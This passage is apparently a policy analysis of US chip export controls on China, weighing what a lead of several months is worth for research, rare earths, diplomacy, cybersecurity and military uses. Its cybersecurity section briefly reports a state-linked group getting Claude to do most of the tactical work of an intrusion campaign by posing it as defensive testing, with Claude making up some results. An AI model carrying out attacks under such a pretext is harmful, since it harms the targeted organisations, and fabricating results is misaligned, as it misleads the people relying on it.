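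The November rule also requires licences for shipments to five countries that don't make chips, including Malaysia and Singapore. Brookings had warned in June that controls on third countries would isolate American suppliers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly predicted that countries facing heavy paperwork under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would eventually buy Chinese chips. For now, these countries have few alternatives to American chips because Huawei can't supply even its home market. Malaysia and Singapore have also tightened their own checks on AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*.

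### Rare earths

Beijing's strongest reply is to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, aircraft and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025, the United States and China agreed a truce that lowered tariffs and suspended some export restrictions, and they later extended it to 10 January 2027. Washington moved to allow H200 sales two months after the truce began.

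Washington has gained little in return for offering to sell China chips. Chinese rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Beijing didn't want the chips, so Washington couldn't use the offer as leverage.

China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rental rule. Two days later, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that Beijing needed to keep negotiating and hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would destroy the truce. China can also take the milder step of letting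 its suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States come back into force. NDTV says the suspension ends in late November 2026, while Tom's Hardware says it ends a year later.

Rare-earth controls would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers, which gain little directly from a lead in AI and would press Washington to compromise. But using them would also give other countries a reason to build their own mines and refineries, much as the chip controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that on the day of the Chinese threat, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. New mines and refineries take years to build, and until they are running, Beijing can make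 stricter chip controls expensive for American industry.

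## What is a lead of several months worth?

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving and on what the leader does with the time. A few months could matter a lot if AI is about to speed up its own development, or if defenders can fix their software before attackers get an equally good model. They matter much less in work that takes years, such as buying weapons and training people to use them. The export controls probably account for about two months of an American lead of six to eight months, so only part of any benefit is due to them.

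### A month has no fixed value

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a lead in months converts into a ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

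If the horizon doubles every four months, a seven-month lead means a horizon about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)). When the best American model can do a task that takes a person ten hours, the best Chinese model can do one that takes about three hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while UK AISI and Anthropic later estimated about four months. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

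| Doubling time | Ratio for a two-month lead | Ratio for a seven-month lead | Chinese task length when the American one is ten hours (seven-month lead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 hours |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 hours |
| 5 months | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 hours |
| 7 months | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 hours |

The time horizon is a rough measure. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, which suits AI models better than most jobs do. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at ten-hour tasks only half the time. METR considers its results above 16 hours untrustworthy because it has too few tasks that long, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026. A model that can do tasks twice as long may not be twice as valuable, because a weaker model may still be able to finish a ten-hour job if a person can split it into two five-hour ones.

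### If AI speeds up AI research

A small lead could grow by itself if a lab's best model helped its researchers build the next one sooner, and that model helped them even more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this has begun. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. CNAS (2025) had already described compute leadership as a self-reinforcing cycle and predicted that the gap between the United States and China should widen. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, when SMIC will still be catching up. If that is right, China's chip shortage will be at its worst during the years when compute matters most.

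There is some evidence that AI is taking over research work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. But research may speed up much less than one would expect from such figures. If AI did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast. Large experiments would probably be in the slow half, because they need chips and time even if AI writes the code quickly.

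Fist and colleagues at the think tank IFP conclude that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but that it is less clear how much this will accelerate AI development. Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily since September 2024, but it covers only released models, so it could fail to reflect a recent acceleration.

The gap between the two countries is also a test of how much compute speeds up research, because the leading American labs already have more of it. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that one of these labs has about 3.5 times as much research compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the compute ratio because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time. At that speed, the American lab would make a year of the Chinese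 lab's progress in 6.3 months, and the gap would lengthen by nearly six months every year.

The measured gap has not grown since early 2025. Either extra compute has sped up research by less than Parrack estimates, or Chinese labs have recovered most of the difference by learning from American models and publications. A small lead would therefore grow only if AI sped up the whole research process and the leader kept the results to itself. The second condition may be harder to meet, since Chinese labs can copy a finished model's skills without repeating the research behind it. They can also buy access to American coding models through resellers and use them in their own research.

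### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings argued in February 2026 that strict chip controls make sense mainly if superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks, is close. The first country to build it might gain a permanent economic and military advantage, so delaying China by even a few years would justify almost any sacrifice. If superintelligence is not close, Brookings argued, strict controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chips replace American ones.

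Supporters of the controls accept part of this reasoning. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that decisions about chip exports depend largely on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a plateau. With China racing at full speed, they wanted Washington to tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". The original controls also rested on a prediction. The historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings cites, says their real cause was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

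Brookings based its case on the claim that AI progress had "hit a wall" and that language models had become interchangeable products. Later progress on task horizons and Epoch AI's index counts against that claim. Brookings also cited Zhipu's GLM-5 as a strong model that relied entirely on Chinese chips. Will DePue's discovery of Nvidia traces in a Zhipu model casts some doubt on this, though it may have been a different model.

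The premise that progress will slow looks weak, but if it did slow, Chinese labs could soon reach the same plateau, and a lead of several months would be worth little. But the controls also reduce how much AI China can run, which matters even if nobody builds superintelligence.

### Copies, price and adoption

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is its total compute, not the quality of its best model. More compute lets American companies serve more customers, test more ideas and sell AI services abroad. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many.

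Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one for American to Chinese compute, somewhat higher than the seven to one implied by Epoch AI's shares. He calculates that America's advantage in daily use could be larger. If China spends half of its one unit of compute on research and the United States spends the same amount from its nine, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. But American labs compete with one another and repeat much of the same research. If they also spent half of their compute on it, the ratio would fall back to nine to one.

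The controls have achieved more by this standard than when measured in months. If they cut China's share of the world's compute from 15 per cent to 10, they added only about two months to the gap between the best US and Chinese models, but they also left China with a third less compute to run AI for its companies, hospitals and government offices. Selling China large numbers of H200s would give up some of this advantage even if the gap hardly changed.

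The number of copies of a model that can be run matters more than a lead of several months only if the model is already good enough for the job. Ten copies of a model that can't find a flaw in a program may be no better than one. Businesses must also have useful work for all the copies.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that compute alone will decide the competition. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers focus less on reaching human-level general AI than on spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. Chinese companies concentrate on cheap models, wide adoption and robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and such "embodied AI" is a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. A JPMorganChase report describes the United States as betting on the most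 capable models and China as betting that adoption and scale will matter more.

Efficiency also reduces the American advantage. If Chinese models did the same work with a third of the compute, a seven-to-one advantage in compute would shrink to little more than two to one. China's chip supply also doesn't limit the use of its open-weight models abroad. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. But downloads are free, so they are a poor measure of how much useful work the models do or what China gains from it.

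### Room to slow down

A lead could also let the United States develop AI more carefully without falling behind. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators in each leading lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

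The present lead is too short to provide that by itself. Suppose Chinese labs kept up their current pace whatever American labs did. With a seven-month lead, American labs could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before Chinese labs caught up. Either way, they would delay their own progress by seven months. The controls have probably added two months to the lead, which would allow two months of delay.

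But Chinese labs might slow down too, because they rely partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. It builds on IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should produce a 13-month lead, and that Chinese labs close about half of it through distillation.

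These figures are uncertain because IFP had little direct evidence of what distillation achieves. The lag formula used earlier suggested that a perfect defence against distillation would add only two to four months, compared with IFP's 6.5. Still, both estimates suggest that Chinese labs would move more slowly without an American lab to follow.

How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead also depends on its form. If American labs kept improving their models but released them six months later, Chinese labs would have six months' less material to learn from, and the real lead might not shrink. A limit on the compute used for research would shrink it more, though by the lag formula, halving the compute for American models would shorten the lead by only about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also relies on the American compute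 advantage to argue that the country can adopt safety rules without losing the race.

Parrack adds that going too fast causes setbacks too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He also points out that a lead is worth little if another country can steal it. A spy who copied a model's weights could erase months of American lead overnight, however much export controls had limited China's chip supply. Leading labs are not on course to keep out a determined state, so he would use part of the time gained to improve their security.

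All this assumes that the leader would choose to slow down. A Chinese lab close behind gives American companies a reason to hurry, but they would compete with one another however far behind China was. Amodei wrote in a second essay that Anthropic had given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and leads others to race too. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, which he called part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States. As long as that is American policy, the government doesn't intend to use the opportunity for caution that the controls create.

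### Do the controls make an agreement with Beijing harder?

Amodei wants both to slow AI down and to keep China behind. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November the US government adopted a rule on remote access much like the one he wanted. Yet he also wrote that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China" (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

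Beijing treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Its commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, the telecoms analyst who expected the gap to persist, said Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. The proposal had little support elsewhere either. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments also said halting AI was not an option.

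International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. One country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the export controls to the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins, a belief that makes the competition look like one only one side can survive.

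Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that fearing a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he worried about what would happen if the US and China were equally matched. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*, he later argued that two equal AI powers would be less stable than two nuclear ones, since each might believe it could win. LawAI, a legal think tank, by contrast thinks a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because a truce can help both countries get transformative AI at around the same time.

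Whether near-equality makes it easier for the two sides to stop depends partly on how each judges its chances. If both expect to win, neither has much reason to stop. If both fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, near-equality helps, because neither has to accept second place. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, models the choice as a two-player game with four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win.

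In one outcome of the model, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The newspaper describes Amodei's proposal as an attempt to prevent this with chip controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. The model has only four inputs and leaves out most of what governments care about, but it does show a weakness in relying on controls alone, which is that they can slow a sprint without making China less willing to attempt one.

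Supporters of the controls reply that a longer lead gives Washington more to bargain with, which is one of the reasons Fist and colleagues give for extending it. But China has to gain something from a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that makes it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. By that reasoning, the chip controls would help most if Washington were willing to relax them as part of a deal. Amodei calls for the largest possible lead, which would be hard to combine with such an exchange.

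So far, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, though agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to slow down. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders' November meeting also went ahead despite the new rule on rented chips.

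Verifying a slowdown in AI development may be a harder problem than resentment over chips. The New Indian Express says Amodei's model for a limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A slowdown would therefore be hard to verify even if Washington lifted every export control. Limits on the number of chips would be easier to check, but counting chips would not show how they were being used.

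### Hacking and the time to repair

A lead of several months can have clear value in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If defenders get it first, they can repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

Suppose the owners of vulnerable machines start installing repairs when a new American model comes out, and fix half of the remaining machines every two months. After four months a quarter of the machines are still vulnerable, and after six months an eighth. The controls have probably added about two months to the general gap, and an extra two months here would halve the number of targets. These rates are only illustrative, but four months is the short end of UK AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking.

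AI models' cyberattack skills are improving quickly enough for a few months to matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. The number of steps thus doubled about every seven months. A full attempt cost only about £65. In UK AISI and CAISI's test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would find those models less useful for an attack.

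This lead helps defenders only if they can use the new model and install the repairs. In June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Extra months also don't protect machines that are never updated. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

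An American lead in AI does little to hold back Chinese hackers who can use American models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got Claude, Anthropic's own model, to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by presenting it as defensive security testing. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check Claude's results because some were made up.

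The American lead does prolong the period in which the most capable hacking tools are under some supervision. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because they were using its service. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, attackers can run it on their own machines, where no company monitors them.

### Armed forces

A lead of a few months matters much less in most military uses, because an armed force has to test a new system, buy it, connect it to its equipment and train people to use it. If that takes three years, starting seven months later makes the total wait about a fifth longer. Procurement delays in either country could easily exceed seven months.

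Armed forces also don't always use the best model they can get. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an open American model, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. They chose a version with 13 billion parameters that was already well behind the frontier but was free, small and easy to modify. One tool from a research paper is not evidence of what the army has put into service, but it does show that military developers can start with a model the controls could not keep from them.

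Compute is not a serious obstacle for a project of this kind. Even Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a much stronger model than that version of Llama, needs only eight H20 chips to run. A shortage would matter more if the army wanted to analyse huge volumes of video or run thousands of AI agents at once. The total supply of chips would then be more important than the age of the model.

A lead of months would matter more if a military could add a new model to existing equipment as quickly as updating an app, which might be possible with software for analysing intelligence or steering drones. Amodei fears a more extreme case, in which advanced AI lets one side see into the other's computer systems unless the other's defences are equally strong. For that to happen, the leader would have to keep its advantage long enough to break into well-protected military networks before the other side disconnected or repaired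 them. The public tests don't show that seven months would be enough.
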